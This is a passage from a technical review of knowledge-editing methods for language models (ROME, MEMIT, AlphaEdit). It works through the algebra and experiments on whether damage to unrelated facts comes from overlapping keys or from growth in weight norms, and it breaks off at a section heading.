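# Telling key overlap from weight-norm growth as causes of spillover from knowledge edits

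## Knowledge edits, their spillover, and the two proposed causes

Knowledge editing corrects or replaces a single fact in a language model by directly changing some of its weights, the numbers set during training. An edit might move a university to another city or give an athlete a different sport. Retraining a large model to fix one fact is far too expensive, while an edit takes seconds. But an edit can also cause spillover, which is any change outside its target fact. The edited model may give wrong answers about similar subjects. After hundreds or thousands of edits, it may also lose earlier edits or stop producing coherent text.

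Researchers have two main explanations for spillover. One is that the internal vectors representing different facts overlap, so a change aimed at one fact also affects others. The other is that repeated edits inflate the edited weight matrix until its output dominates the rest of the model. Both could be true, and they are hard to tell apart because a long run of edits usually both adds more overlapping changes and inflates the matrix.

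### One edit, from prompt to weight change

Most work on spillover concerns locate-then-edit methods, which change a fact by computing an update to one or a few of the model's matrices. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced an early method of this kind, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), and CounterFact, a test set of 21,919 false facts to write into models. One CounterFact record changes the location of Gazi University's headquarters from Ankara, the true location, to Glasgow.

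These models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each word separately. To locate the facts, Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts, then restored the model's internal states one at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The MLPs in the middle layers mattered most, at the point where the model reads the last token (word or piece of a word) of the subject's name. ROME therefore edits the output matrix of one of these MLPs.

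To edit the fact about Gazi University, ROME first computes the key, the vector that enters this matrix when the model reads the subject. It averages this vector over several inputs, each consisting of a short random text followed by the university's name. The vector that the matrix returns for the key is called the value.

The next step uses gradient descent, a procedure that adjusts numbers step by step to reduce an error, to find a new value. This value is an output vector that makes the model complete "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow". A second term in the error penalizes any change in how the model continues "Gazi University is a", which helps the model keep identifying it as a university. The weights have not changed yet. The edit residual is the new value minus the value that the matrix returned just before the edit.

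Finally, ROME writes the new value into the matrix using a formula that gives the answer directly, without a search (a "closed-form" solution). After the update, the key returns exactly the new value, while the outputs for ordinary keys change as little as possible on average. ROME estimates what ordinary keys look like from 100,000 samples of Wikipedia text. Even when the average change is small, the outputs for the few keys that resemble the edited key can change a lot.

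Three methods recur in the experiments:

- ROME edits one fact at one layer and forces an exact match between key and new value. Its authors built it to study how models store facts and did not intend it for editing at scale.
- MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, spreads each change over several layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights) and can solve for thousands of facts together. It gives up the exact match for a compromise between writing the new values and keeping the old outputs.
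- AlphaEdit, from Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, adds a projection that removes from the update whatever would act on a large sample of keys for existing knowledge. A further term protects the keys of earlier edits.

Batch editing solves for all the new facts at once, starting from the original model, while sequential editing applies edits one after another to an already edited model. Many experiments mix the two. Fang and colleagues, for example, wrote 2,000 facts in successive batches of 100. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) reports that, on a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, batch editing still works after 10,000 edits, whereas sequential editing tends to lose earlier edits and degrade the model's general abilities.

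### What an edit can damage

CounterFact scores an edit on several counts, and the Gazi University record shows how.

Efficacy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one, here Glasgow over Ankara. Generalization is the same measure on rephrased prompts, such as "Gazi University is headquartered in". Specificity (also called locality or the neighborhood score) is the share of prompts about other subjects for which the edited model still gives the original answer a higher probability than the new one. This record has ten such prompts, about the Turkish Historical Society, the broadcaster TRT Haber and other institutions in Ankara. Meng and colleagues chose such neighbors because they expected subjects that share an attribute to lie close together inside the model and so to be most affected by an edit.

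Fluency measures how varied the model's generated text is, using the entropy of its two- and three-word sequences. The score drops when the model repeats itself, as in the MEMIT paper's example, "baseball baseball baseball". A fluent model scores a little above 600, while the other measures are percentages.

Meng and colleagues applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, with MEMIT as a batch and with ROME one fact at a time:

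| GPT-J | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 622.4 |
| MEMIT, batch | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 619.9 |
| ROME, one at a time | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 589.6 |

The ROME row shows a badly damaged model. Each percentage is based on a comparison of only two answers, so a model that has lost the facts scores about 50 by chance, and a specificity of 50 does not mean that half the neighbors survived. Fluency barely dropped, but varied text can still be nonsense, and a separate score for how well the generated text matches reference articles fell from 29.4 to 3.3. The two methods differ in more than the order of the edits, so the table does not isolate the effect of editing in sequence.

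Single edits do far less harm. When Meng and colleagues tested ROME edits one at a time on GPT-2 XL, a smaller model, efficacy was 100 and specificity was 75.4, compared with 78.1 in the unedited model.

It helps to keep three possible casualties apart: facts about other subjects, earlier edits, and general abilities.

Local spillover is damage to particular other facts, such as those about similar subjects, and specificity is the usual test for it. This damage can build up slowly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that the neighborhood score declined continuously over 2,000 sequential MEMIT edits on GPT-J. With ROME, the score declined in the same way, but the gradual phase before the model broke down was much shorter.

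Experimenters can detect the loss of earlier edits only by retesting them, for example by computing an efficacy score over all the edited facts at the end of the run. A score taken right after each edit doesn't measure this loss.

General collapse is the loss of fluency and of unrelated abilities across nearly all inputs. Researchers usually check for it with standard language tasks unrelated to the edited facts, such as answering exam questions, judging the sentiment of a film review or spotting an ungrammatical sentence. When Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3, scores on six such tasks were falling rapidly toward zero after 2,000 edits with the older methods. AlphaEdit kept them at the original level through 3,000 edits.

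A model can lose specificity while keeping most of its fluency. In the same study, 2,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered Llama 3's fluency only slightly, from 635 to 622, but reduced its specificity from 89 to 68. The edited model still wrote well but gave many new wrong answers about neighboring subjects. Under the same conditions, MEMIT reduced both measures substantially, with fluency falling to 437 and specificity to 52.

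### Superposition and the weight norm

The usual explanation for why the vectors for different facts overlap is superposition, which means storing more features than there are dimensions. The features' directions are then nearly, but not exactly, orthogonal (at right angles), so a vector along one has a small component along another. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated the effect in small artificial networks.

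Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, illustrate superposition with a network of three neurons. Three neurons span a three-dimensional space, which has room for only three features at right angles to one another. If there are six features, some must share part of a direction. The most even arrangement places them along the six axes that join opposite corners of an icosahedron, and every pair of axes is still only about 63 degrees apart. Spaces with thousands of dimensions hold a great many directions that are almost at right angles, but these still overlap slightly.

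The relevant quantity for editing is key overlap, the fraction of an edit's residual that is added to another key's output. It is zero when the edit's key and the other key are orthogonal after whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the model's ordinary keys equal variance in every direction.

The weight norm is the size of the edited matrix. The usual measure is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Take a matrix with two rows and two columns, in coordinates that are already white:

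$$W=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \|W\|=\sqrt{9+16}=5$$

For the key (1, 0) this matrix returns the value (3, 0). Suppose an edit replaces that value with (0, 3). The first column of the matrix becomes (0, 3) and the norm is still 5. A second key, (0, 1), is orthogonal to the edited one, so it still returns (0, 4). But a third key, (0.6, 0.8), has an overlap of 0.6 with the edited key, so the edit spills over and changes its output from (1.8, 3.2) to (0, 5), even though the norm has not grown.

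If the edit writes (0, 6) instead, the norm rises to about 7.2 and the third key's output moves to (0, 6.8), a bigger shift at the same overlap. The output for the orthogonal key still doesn't change.

### What the authors claim

Hu and colleagues make the strongest claim for overlap. They call superposition the "fundamental reason" that lifelong editing (their term for a long run of sequential edits) fails. They derive how a series of ROME-style edits changes every other key's output and find no change if all the keys are orthogonal after whitening, which would make editing lossless. If the keys are not orthogonal, they argue, interference with both original knowledge and earlier edits accumulates with each edit until the model fails.

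They then measured overlap in eleven models and found some in every layer. Their most vivid example is a pair of Russian names, Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, whose overlap exceeds 0.95 in the first layer of four models and reaches 1.00 in GPT-J. An edit to that layer that changes Mayakovsky's native language to French also changes Bukovsky's. This example is extreme, and MEMIT's edits to GPT-J start a few layers higher. The broader argument rests on the derivation and on overlaps measured in unedited models. It shows how damage can spread, but not whether reducing overlap would keep an edited model working longer.

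*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) points to two other causes, both of which arise during a long run of edits. One is over-optimized activations, which occur when the search for a new value continues long after the model already produces the new fact. Llama 3 assigned an average probability of 0.49 to facts it had learned in training, but 0.75 to facts written by AlphaEdit.

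The other proposed cause is continuous growth of the weight norm. Over 10,000 sequential edits to Llama 3, the norm of the edited matrices rose to more than ten times its original value under MEMIT and to about twice under AlphaEdit. A transformer adds up the outputs of all its layers, so a layer with much larger outputs dominates the sum. Before editing, layer 8 supplied about 1% of the total size of these outputs. It supplied 7% after the AlphaEdit run and almost 40% after the MEMIT run, when all the edited layers together supplied 85%. Gupta and colleagues call this "importance hacking", meaning that the edits succeed partly because the edited layers' outputs outweigh those of the rest of the model, which other tasks still need. This version presents both causes as hypotheses, while the conference version, *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (2025), states them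 as findings.

In *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a loop they call norm feedback. Earlier edits increase the matrix's norm, the larger norm leads the search to larger new values, and writing those values increases the norm again. On their analysis, the norm grows roughly exponentially, which would explain why a model can seem to work normally for hundreds of edits and then fail abruptly.

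Most of the dispute is about key overlap and norm growth, but *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) describes the primary failure as degradation of the matrix's dominant subspaces, the few directions along which the matrix acts most strongly.

The cause of spillover determines how to improve an editor. If key overlap is responsible, the editor should separate the keys, or at least keep each update away from the keys of other facts, whereas if norm growth is responsible, it should limit the size of the matrix or of the values that go into it. Either remedy may leave the other problem in place, and results on Llama 3 already suggest this. Liu and colleagues rescale every new value to a fixed reference length. After a long run of single edits, efficacy was 98 and fluency was high, but specificity had fallen from 90 before editing to 60. Gupta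 and colleagues, who combine a limit on the norm with earlier stopping of the value search, also ended with a specificity of 60 after 10,000 edits. Overlapping keys are an obvious candidate explanation for the 30-point drop, though neither result proves it.

AlphaEdit instead steers its updates away from existing keys. It did well at 2,000 edits, but Gupta and colleagues found that by 10,000 edits the weight norm had doubled, fluency had fallen to 466, and specificity had fallen to 53, close to chance.

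## How key overlap and weight norm combine in the algebra of an edit

An edit changes one or a few of the model's weight matrices and leaves the rest unchanged. Damage to another fact must therefore begin as a change in an edited matrix's output for some key. For ROME, this change has an exact formula, and both proposed causes, key overlap and weight-norm growth, appear in it.

### From one edit to the interference sum

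ROME replaces the matrix $W$ with one that returns the new value $v_e$ for the edited fact's key $k_e$. Of the many matrices that do this, it uses the one that changes the outputs for ordinary keys least, in average squared distance. If the update is $\Delta$, this average is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\Delta C\Delta^\top$, where $C$ is the average of $kk^\top$ over all ordinary keys. $C$ is therefore the only information about those keys that ROME needs.

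ROME minimizes this quantity under the condition $\Delta k_e=r$, where $r=v_e-Wk_e$ is the edit residual. The method of Lagrange multipliers reduces the problem to $\Delta C=\lambda k_e^\top$, with an unknown vector $\lambda$. Multiplying by the inverse of $C$, and using the condition to find $\lambda$, gives

$$\Delta=\frac{r\,(C^{-1}k_e)^\top}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}$$

This is a rank-one matrix, a single column vector times a single row vector. Its effect on any key is to take the key's dot product with a fixed vector and add that many copies of $r$ to the old output. For $k_e$ itself the number of copies is exactly 1, which is why the edit works. For another key $k_j$ the number is the key overlap:

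$$p(k_e,k_j)=\frac{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1}k_e}$$

Hu and colleagues extend this to a run of edits. Each edit adds its update to the matrix that the previous edits left behind, so after $n$ edits the output for an untouched key has changed by

$$(W_n-W_0)\,k_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(k_{e_i},k_j)\,r_i,\qquad r_i=v_{e_i}-W_{i-1}k_{e_i}$$

They call this sum the interference term. For a fact that was itself edited during the run, only later edits contribute to the sum, so the earliest edits are subject to the most interference.

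The sum is exact as long as the keys do not change. MEMIT edits several layers, and a change to layer 4 alters the keys that reach layer 5, an effect the formula omits. The same effect limits a result in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, which proves that sequential updates can reproduce a batch solution for a single layer or for layers with independent targets. The result can fail when updates to lower layers shift the keys and residuals above them.

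Within one layer, MEMIT's tradeoff between fitting new values and preserving old outputs only scales the result. If a single edit changes the output for the edited key by 90% of the residual, it changes the output for another key by $0.9p$ times the residual. Methods that protect earlier edits, such as AlphaEdit, add the old edit keys to $C$, which lowers the overlap between each new edit and earlier ones.

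### What the coefficient measures

The matrix $C^{-1}$ in the formula does the whitening. If $z=C^{-1/2}k$ stands for a key in whitened coordinates, then

$$p(k_i,k_j)=\frac{z_i\cdot z_j}{\|z_i\|^2}$$

This is a dot product divided by the squared length of the edited key.

Keys with a large raw cosine can be orthogonal after whitening. Suppose a model has only two ordinary keys, (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their cosine is 0.8, mostly because both have a large first entry. $C$ is diagonal with entries 9 and 1, so the whitened keys are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles, and an edit to one has no effect on the other. A large raw cosine between two subjects' keys is therefore weak evidence that editing one will disturb the other.

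The coefficient also depends on which of the two keys is edited, because the formula divides by the length of the edited key only. In the first layer of GPT2-Small, Hu and colleagues found that an edit to Vladimir Mayakovsky would pass 98% of its residual to Vladimir Bukovsky, while an edit to Bukovsky would pass 87% to Mayakovsky. The product of these two figures is the squared cosine of the angle between the whitened keys, so the cosine is about 0.92. Overlap can also be negative, and then the other key's output moves in the opposite direction.

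*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) derives the same condition for MEMIT-style updates: an old key keeps its output if it is orthogonal to the edited keys in whitened space. It then argues that unrelated concepts are statistically independent, so their whitened vectors are uncorrelated and their product is close to zero. This is fair on average, but individual products still scatter around zero by an amount set by the definition of $C$. Over ordinary keys, the mean of $p^2$ is exactly $1/\|z_e\|^2$, and a typical whitened key has a squared length equal to its number of entries. Keys in GPT-2 XL have 6,400 entries, so a typical edit passes about 1/80 of its residual, a little over 1%, to an unrelated key.

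Whether such small amounts matter depends on how they add up. Hu and colleagues write that the interference accumulates linearly and eventually tends toward infinity. Under the formula, this is possible but not inevitable. After 2,000 edits with residuals of equal length and an overlap of 1/80 each, an unrelated output would move by 25 residual lengths if every contribution pointed the same way. If the directions were independent and random, most of the contributions would cancel, and the output would move by roughly 0.56 residual lengths.

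The direction of the residuals is thus a third quantity to watch, and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (2026) builds an editing method on it. The paper considers two edits and takes the inner product of their updates. When this is large and positive, the updates reinforce each other and disturb other knowledge more. In whitened coordinates the inner product factors neatly:

$$\langle\Delta_a,\Delta_b\rangle=\frac{(r_a\cdot r_b)\,(z_a\cdot z_b)}{\|z_a\|^2\,\|z_b\|^2}$$

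It vanishes if either the keys or the residuals are orthogonal, and the paper's method acts on the residuals. Orthogonal residuals keep two edits from adding up in the same direction, but each edit still adds $p$ times its own residual to every overlapping key.

### What an edit adds to the weight norm

Liu and colleagues derive the matching formula for the weight norm. They first leave out whitening by setting $C$ to the identity matrix, so that the update is $\Delta=r\,k_e^\top/\|k_e\|^2$. Expanding the squared Frobenius norm of $W+\Delta$ gives

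$$\|W+\Delta\|^2=\|W\|^2+\frac{\|r\|^2+2\,r\cdot v_{\text{old}}}{\|k_e\|^2}$$

where $v_{\text{old}}=Wk_e$. Since the new value is $v_{\text{old}}+r$, the numerator is just the difference between two squared lengths, and the result is their Lemma 3.1:

$$\|W+\Delta\|^2-\|W\|^2=\frac{\|v_e\|^2-\|v_{\text{old}}\|^2}{\|k_e\|^2}$$

If we choose the input axes so that one lies along the key, the edit replaces a single column of the matrix and leaves the others unchanged. The norm rises if the new column is longer than the old one and falls if it is shorter.

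With whitening, the same identity holds for $WC^{1/2}$ and the whitened key, but it no longer describes the ordinary norm of $W$. For example, suppose $W$ is the 2×2 identity, $C$ is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, and an edit changes the value for the key (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, −1). The old and new values have the same length, so the squared norm of $WC^{1/2}$ stays at 5, but the squared norm of $W$ drops from 2 to 1.52. Most plots of norm growth show the ordinary norm of matrices edited with whitening, so the lemma explains the trend in these plots better than the exact values.

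The two formulas are easiest to see together in an example without whitening. Let $W$ be the 2×2 identity, the edit key (1, 0) and the residual (0, 5). The value for this key goes from (1, 0) to (1, 5), and the matrix becomes

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The squared norm was 2. By the lemma, it grows by 26 − 1 = 25 to 27, which matches the sum of the squared entries of $W_1$.

The edit did not target the probe keys (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first is orthogonal to the edit key and still returns (0, 1), although the squared weight norm is more than 13 times what it was. The second has an overlap of 0.6 with the edit key, so the edit adds 0.6 times the residual, or (0, 3), to its output. That output changes from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.6, 3.8), and its length grows from 1 to 3.85.

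Suppose that (0.6, 0.8) is the key of the next fact to edit. The second edit starts from a value of length 3.85, where the original matrix would have returned a value of length 1. What this does to the norm depends on what the edit writes:

| Second edit, on the key (0.6, 0.8) | Squared norm it would add to the original matrix | Squared norm it adds after the first edit |
|---|---|---|
| Residual (0, 5) | 33 | 63 |
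| Residual (0, −5) | 17 | −13 |
| Any new value of squared length 26 | 25 | 11.2 |

A longer starting value doesn't by itself cause runaway growth. If the new value has a fixed length, a longer start slows growth, because the edit has more to remove. Among the rows, growth speeds up only in the first, where the new residual points the same way as what the first edit left behind. It would also speed up if the residuals became longer.

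### Two factors of one product

The following points are inferences from the algebra of the interference sum and the lemma taken together. Apart from the measurements cited along the way, no experiment supports them.

Edits do not change the matrix's output for a key that is orthogonal, after whitening, to every edit key, no matter how much norm they add. Each term in the interference sum is zero for such a key, however long the residuals are. These keys become scarce over a long run of edits. In GPT-2 XL, if 6,400 edits have linearly independent keys, those keys span the whole space, so no other key can be orthogonal to all of them.

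Norm feedback also needs overlap, since an edit can only inherit inflation from an earlier one if its key picks up some of the earlier residual. Liu and colleagues report that as the squared weight norm grew, the average squared lengths of both the old and the new values rose roughly in a straight line. The slope was steeper for the new values, which makes the predicted growth exponential. If later keys did not overlap with earlier ones, the old values would keep their original lengths however large the matrix became. So the fit offered as evidence for norm feedback is also indirect evidence of overlap between edits. This evidence isn't conclusive, because MEMIT's edits to lower layers can also shift the keys that reach higher layers.

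The other half of the loop is that new values must outgrow old ones. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* supports this with upper limits on the weight norm that assume keys and residuals of bounded length. If a method ignores earlier edits, the norm can grow at most in proportion to the number of edits. If it protects the keys of earlier edits, growth is at most logarithmic, because each new update must share the matrix with more protected keys. For updates that exactly reproduce the batch solution, the norm stays below a constant. Yet in several of the paper's sequential runs, the norm grows explosively shortly before collapse. The paper attributes this to the assumed bounds on keys and residuals, which can themselves scale with the weights. This is the feedback that Liu and colleagues describe.

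The batch-equivalent method breaks the feedback loop by taking every key and residual from the original model, so an inflated matrix has no influence on later targets. On Qwen3-8B, the norm of the most affected layer rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, and the norms of the other four edited layers rose by 4% to 12%. The method also protects earlier keys, so these results don't isolate the effect of feedback.

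Overlap can also inflate the update directly. Suppose a batch contains two facts whose whitened keys have length 1 and an overlap of 0.9, and the editor must give them opposite residuals of equal length. The update must then produce opposite changes from nearly identical inputs, and the smallest update that does so has ten times the squared norm it would have with orthogonal keys. If the two residuals are equal instead, the overlap makes the update smaller.

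At the edited matrix, the distance an edit moves a key's output is the product of the key overlap and the length of the residual, and each explanation describes one of these factors. A small overlap with a very large residual can move the output as far as a large overlap with an ordinary residual. The weight norm reflects the residual's length only indirectly, because replacing a value with another of equal length leaves the norm unchanged.

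A better measure is the norm of the total update, $W_n-W_0$, in whitened coordinates. By the definition of $C$, its square equals the average squared change in output over ordinary keys:

$$\|(W_n-W_0)\,C^{1/2}\|^2=\operatorname{average}\ \|(W_n-W_0)\,k\|^2$$

So this norm gives the typical size of spillover at the matrix, and the overlaps determine which keys get more or less than that.

The algebra doesn't determine which factor does the damage in practice. That takes experiments, and they need to measure more than norms. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* describes an experiment that shows why. The experimenters split the weight matrices of Llama 3 into their singular directions, which are separate input directions that the matrix amplifies by different amounts. They sorted these from strongest to weakest into ten groups, each with a tenth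 of the total strength. Then they added random noise that acted on one group at a time, always scaled to the same Frobenius norm. Noise on the two strongest groups sharply reduced scores on general language tasks, whereas noise on the three weakest had little effect.

Weight changes of equal norm can evidently do very unequal damage, and their overlap with ordinary keys may be the reason. The strongest group contains the fewest directions, so the noise there is more concentrated, and ordinary keys may well have large components along those directions. But the experiment used random noise instead of edits and did not measure this overlap.

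### From the edited matrix to the model's output

A changed output still has to reach the model's prediction. In a transformer it does so through the residual stream, a running sum to which every layer adds its output. Gupta and colleagues write the final state as the initial word vector plus the outputs of all attention parts and all MLPs:

$$h^{L}=h^{0}+\sum_{i=1}^{L}a^{i}+\sum_{i=1}^{L}m^{i}$$

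Each part of a layer rescales the stream to a standard size before using it, and the model does the same before it predicts a word. A layer's influence therefore depends on how large its output is compared with the rest of the sum. Take two outputs of length 1 at right angles. After their sum is rescaled to length 1, each contributes 0.71. If the first grows to length 10, the second contributes only 0.10, even though it hasn't changed. An edit that inflates a single matrix can shrink the contribution of unedited layers in the same way.

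Rescaling may also explain why residuals get longer during a run. When the stream is long, a correction of a given length turns it by a smaller angle, so the search for a new value needs a longer correction to make the model produce the new fact. This is a conjecture, but if true, it would complete the feedback loop.

If relative size is what matters, growth across all layers at once should be fairly harmless. Consistent with this, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) found in *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing* that the norms of Llama 2's weight matrices rose after every kind of ordinary further training they examined, including training on 20 billion tokens of Python code. They see no harm in this growth, and believe that is because all the matrices grow together, though they didn't test that explanation.

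Gupta and colleagues directly measured relative size in edited models. They ran Llama 3 on 30,000 Wikipedia examples before and after making 10,000 edits in batches of 100, and recorded the length of the output from every attention part and MLP. The shares given earlier for layer 8, which rose from 1% to 7% under AlphaEdit and to almost 40% under MEMIT, are shares of the sum of these lengths.

If layer 8 has 40% of the total and all the unedited parts together have 15%, as the MEMIT figures indicate, then layer 8's output has grown well over a hundredfold relative to theirs. The norm of the edited matrices rose much less, to somewhat more than ten times its original value. One possible explanation is that the added weight lies along directions that ordinary keys share, so ordinary text activates it far more often than chance would suggest. Key overlap would then be contributing to what looks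 like a pure norm effect. The other is that the unedited layers have started to produce outputs with smaller norms.

One result gives some support for shorter outputs, although it at first seems to contradict the whole account. Gupta, Fang and colleagues edited layer 17 of GPT-2 XL with ROME, one fact at a time, and measured the length of the residual stream after each layer on a million tokens of Wikipedia text. The length did not change up to layer 17. In later layers, the stream became shorter as edits accumulated, even though the edited matrix had grown. After 2,000 edits, the stream at layer 40 was only about half its original length.

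The direction of the stream also changed. The researchers had trained simple classifiers on the unedited model to identify which of two layers a vector came from, and these were almost always right. On the edited model, the classifiers began to fail just after the edited layer, and after 2,000 edits they assigned many vectors to the wrong layer.

One of the two papers reports each part's share of the summed output lengths, and the other reports the length of the sum of the outputs. A part's share can rise while the sum gets shorter. Suppose an edited layer contributes 1 unit to a stream of length 10 and later layers contribute the other 9, all in the same direction. If the edited layer's contribution grows to 3 and that of the later layers falls to 2, the stream's length halves while the edited layer's share rises from 10% to 60%. Gupta, Fang and colleagues reconcile the findings this way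 in a single sentence, saying that outputs from the edited matrices grow and those from subsequent layers shrink.

This is plausible, since fewer neurons in later layers would respond to a stream that points in an unfamiliar direction, and those layers would then add less to it. But the published shares can't confirm it, because the edited layer's percentage rises whether its own output grows or the other layers' outputs shrink. It is also a little surprising that the stream in GPT-2 XL did not get longer right after layer 17, where a larger output should show up first. Perhaps the edited layer's output was still small next to the rest of the stream, or partly opposed it. ROME's updates may also have had little overlap with the keys of ordinary Wikipedia text.

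The two experiments also differ in model, editing method and number of edits. The model is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Gupta and colleagues also found raised shares for the edited layers of GPT-2 XL under AlphaEdit, MEMIT and a batch version of ROME. Measuring the absolute length of every layer's output and of the stream in one edited model would show whether the reconciliation is right.

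## Spillover patterns that only one of the two causes predicts

Spillover at the edited matrix is the key overlap multiplied by the edit residual, so damage requires both. The two explanations still predict different failures in the edited model. If overlap is the main cause, ordinary-sized residuals are enough to cause damage, mostly where overlaps are large. If norm growth is the main cause, the edited layer's outputs become so large that even small overlaps matter and the other layers lose influence.

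| | Key overlap | Weight-norm growth |
|---|---|---|
| When damage starts | With the first edit | After many edits, once the matrix has grown |
| What it affects | Facts whose keys overlap strongly with an edited key | Nearly all prompts, including unrelated skills |
| What the wrong output looks like | The new answer, given for another subject | Repetition or nonsense |
| What the amount depends on | Which facts the editor changes | The accumulated size of the updates |

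No row is decisive alone. One huge update can do general damage early, and many small overlaps can add up over a long run.

### Damage from the first edit

If key overlap causes spillover, even a first edit should damage some other facts, because keys already overlap in the unedited model. Restoring the original weights after every edit tests this without letting the norm build up. *Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) did this for 5,000 CounterFact edits to GPT-J, using a corrected version of ROME, and specificity averaged 80.6. Meng and colleagues had measured 83.5 for the unedited model, so a single edit seems to lower specificity by about three points, although the two scores may come from different samples of facts.

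The effect is much larger when keys nearly coincide. *MEMIT-Merge* (2025) tests MEMIT on two sets of false facts that differ only in their subjects. Each fact in one set has its own subject, while all the facts in the other share one subject and therefore have almost the same key. With the shared subject, MEMIT's success rate dropped sharply at a batch of two edits and was below 50% at ten. Batch size made virtually no difference when each fact had its own subject.

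*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) reports a similar result for pairs of MEMIT edits to GPT-J. When both edits concerned the same subject, the cosine between their keys was close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the subjects differed.

Two edits are too few for norm feedback to build up, so overlap can evidently do damage without it. But these experiments use nearly the largest overlap possible, and the damage is to other edits, not the model's original knowledge. They don't show how much of the ordinary loss of specificity comes from overlap.

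### How overlap is distributed

That depends on how many facts overlap and by how much. Hu and colleagues randomly chose 128 CounterFact facts from those that all their models complete correctly. For each layer, they read each fact's key at the last token of the subject and computed $p$ for every pair, which gave a 128 by 128 matrix. They did this for three sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia (a family of open models) and two of Llama 2, as well as for GPT-J, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

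In every model, the overlap values had a sharp peak at zero and heavy tails, meaning that most pairs of facts barely overlap and a few overlap strongly. In GPT-J's first layer, 14 of the 16,256 values off the diagonal are 1.00, and the next highest is 0.13. An edit to such a layer should leave almost all other facts unchanged and change a few as much as its target.

The values were also more concentrated around zero in larger models. Hu and colleagues measured this with kurtosis, which rises when rare extreme values account for more of a distribution's spread. Kurtosis tended to increase with model size within the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 families, and they conclude that larger models store knowledge with less superposition.

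Part of this trend may come from the number of dimensions alone. The typical overlap between unrelated keys shrinks as keys gain dimensions, from about 1/55 in GPT2-Small to 1/128 in GPT-J. If the typical overlap shrinks while a few pairs keep an overlap near 1, kurtosis rises, even though those pairs are as exposed to spillover as before. Mayakovsky and Bukovsky are such a pair, since their overlap is no lower in GPT-J than in GPT2-Small.

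Hu and colleagues claim that an edit to Mayakovsky's native language also changes Bukovsky's. Their evidence is a case study of overlaps, which lists the 20 highest values of $p$ in each of four models, measured before any editing. The case study reports no edits or model outputs, so the claim is best read as a prediction from the formula.

### Shared features or superposition

Hu and colleagues attribute the overlaps to superposition, but two Russian writers named Vladimir might overlap because they have a lot in common. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, distinguishes these explanations using a network that represents colored shapes. If the network has one direction for each color and one for each shape, a green square and a green circle overlap because both are green, which Olah calls composition. In superposition, unrelated things overlap because the network has too few dimensions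 to keep them apart.

The interference formula gives the same spillover whether keys overlap because of shared features or superposition, so the objection does not count against key overlap as a cause. But overlap from shared features should affect recognizably related facts and persist in larger models, while overlap from superposition can connect any two facts and should shrink as dimensions are added.

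Most of the strongest pairs on Hu and colleagues' lists are plainly related, such as "Croatia" and "Independent State of Croatia". Another pairs the University of Washington with itself, using "is based in" and "is located in". "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" look like better evidence for superposition, since rival companies make them. Their overlap is 0.94 or 0.82 in GPT2-Small, depending on the direction, and 1.00 in GPT-J.

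A simpler explanation is that both names end in the token "1", where Hu and colleagues read the key. This is because GPT-2's tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, separates numbers from punctuation, as *TokSuite* (2025) describes. GPT-J uses the same tokenizer, and its first layer has no access to the rest of the name at that position.

Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, explain the relevant design, which their model takes from GPT-J. Most transformers run a layer's attention first and then pass the result to its MLP. GPT-J runs both at once on the same input $x$ and adds up the results:

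$$x+\text{Attention}(\text{LN}(x))+\text{MLP}(\text{LN}(x))$$

LN is the rescaling step. In the first layer, $x$ is the stored vector for the current token, and information about word order enters only through attention. The first MLP's key therefore depends only on that token, so any two subjects that end in the same token have a key overlap of exactly 1.00.

The rest of GPT-J's list fits this account. All seven pairs with an overlap of 1.00 end in the same word or the same letters, including the French names Trabaud and Rambaud. The next pair, at 0.13, is "Windows 2000" and "Honda S2000". The number follows a space in one name and a letter in the other, so the tokens are similar but not identical. GPT-2 runs attention before the MLP and adds position information to the input, which would explain why the same pairs have high but imperfect overlaps in that model.

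"Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" share a trivial feature, the "1" token, so the pair is not evidence for superposition. An edit to GPT-J's first layer aimed at Windows 8.1 would change the MLP's output for every "1" token in any text.

Editors normally work in later layers, where attention has already added information from the rest of the name. Hu and colleagues found lower kurtosis in those layers, but their named examples all come from the first layer, so those examples are weak evidence about which facts an ordinary ROME or MEMIT edit would affect. The many overlaps near zero could reflect superposition, but unrelated random directions in a space of this size would also have small overlaps.

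### A few facts or nearly all prompts

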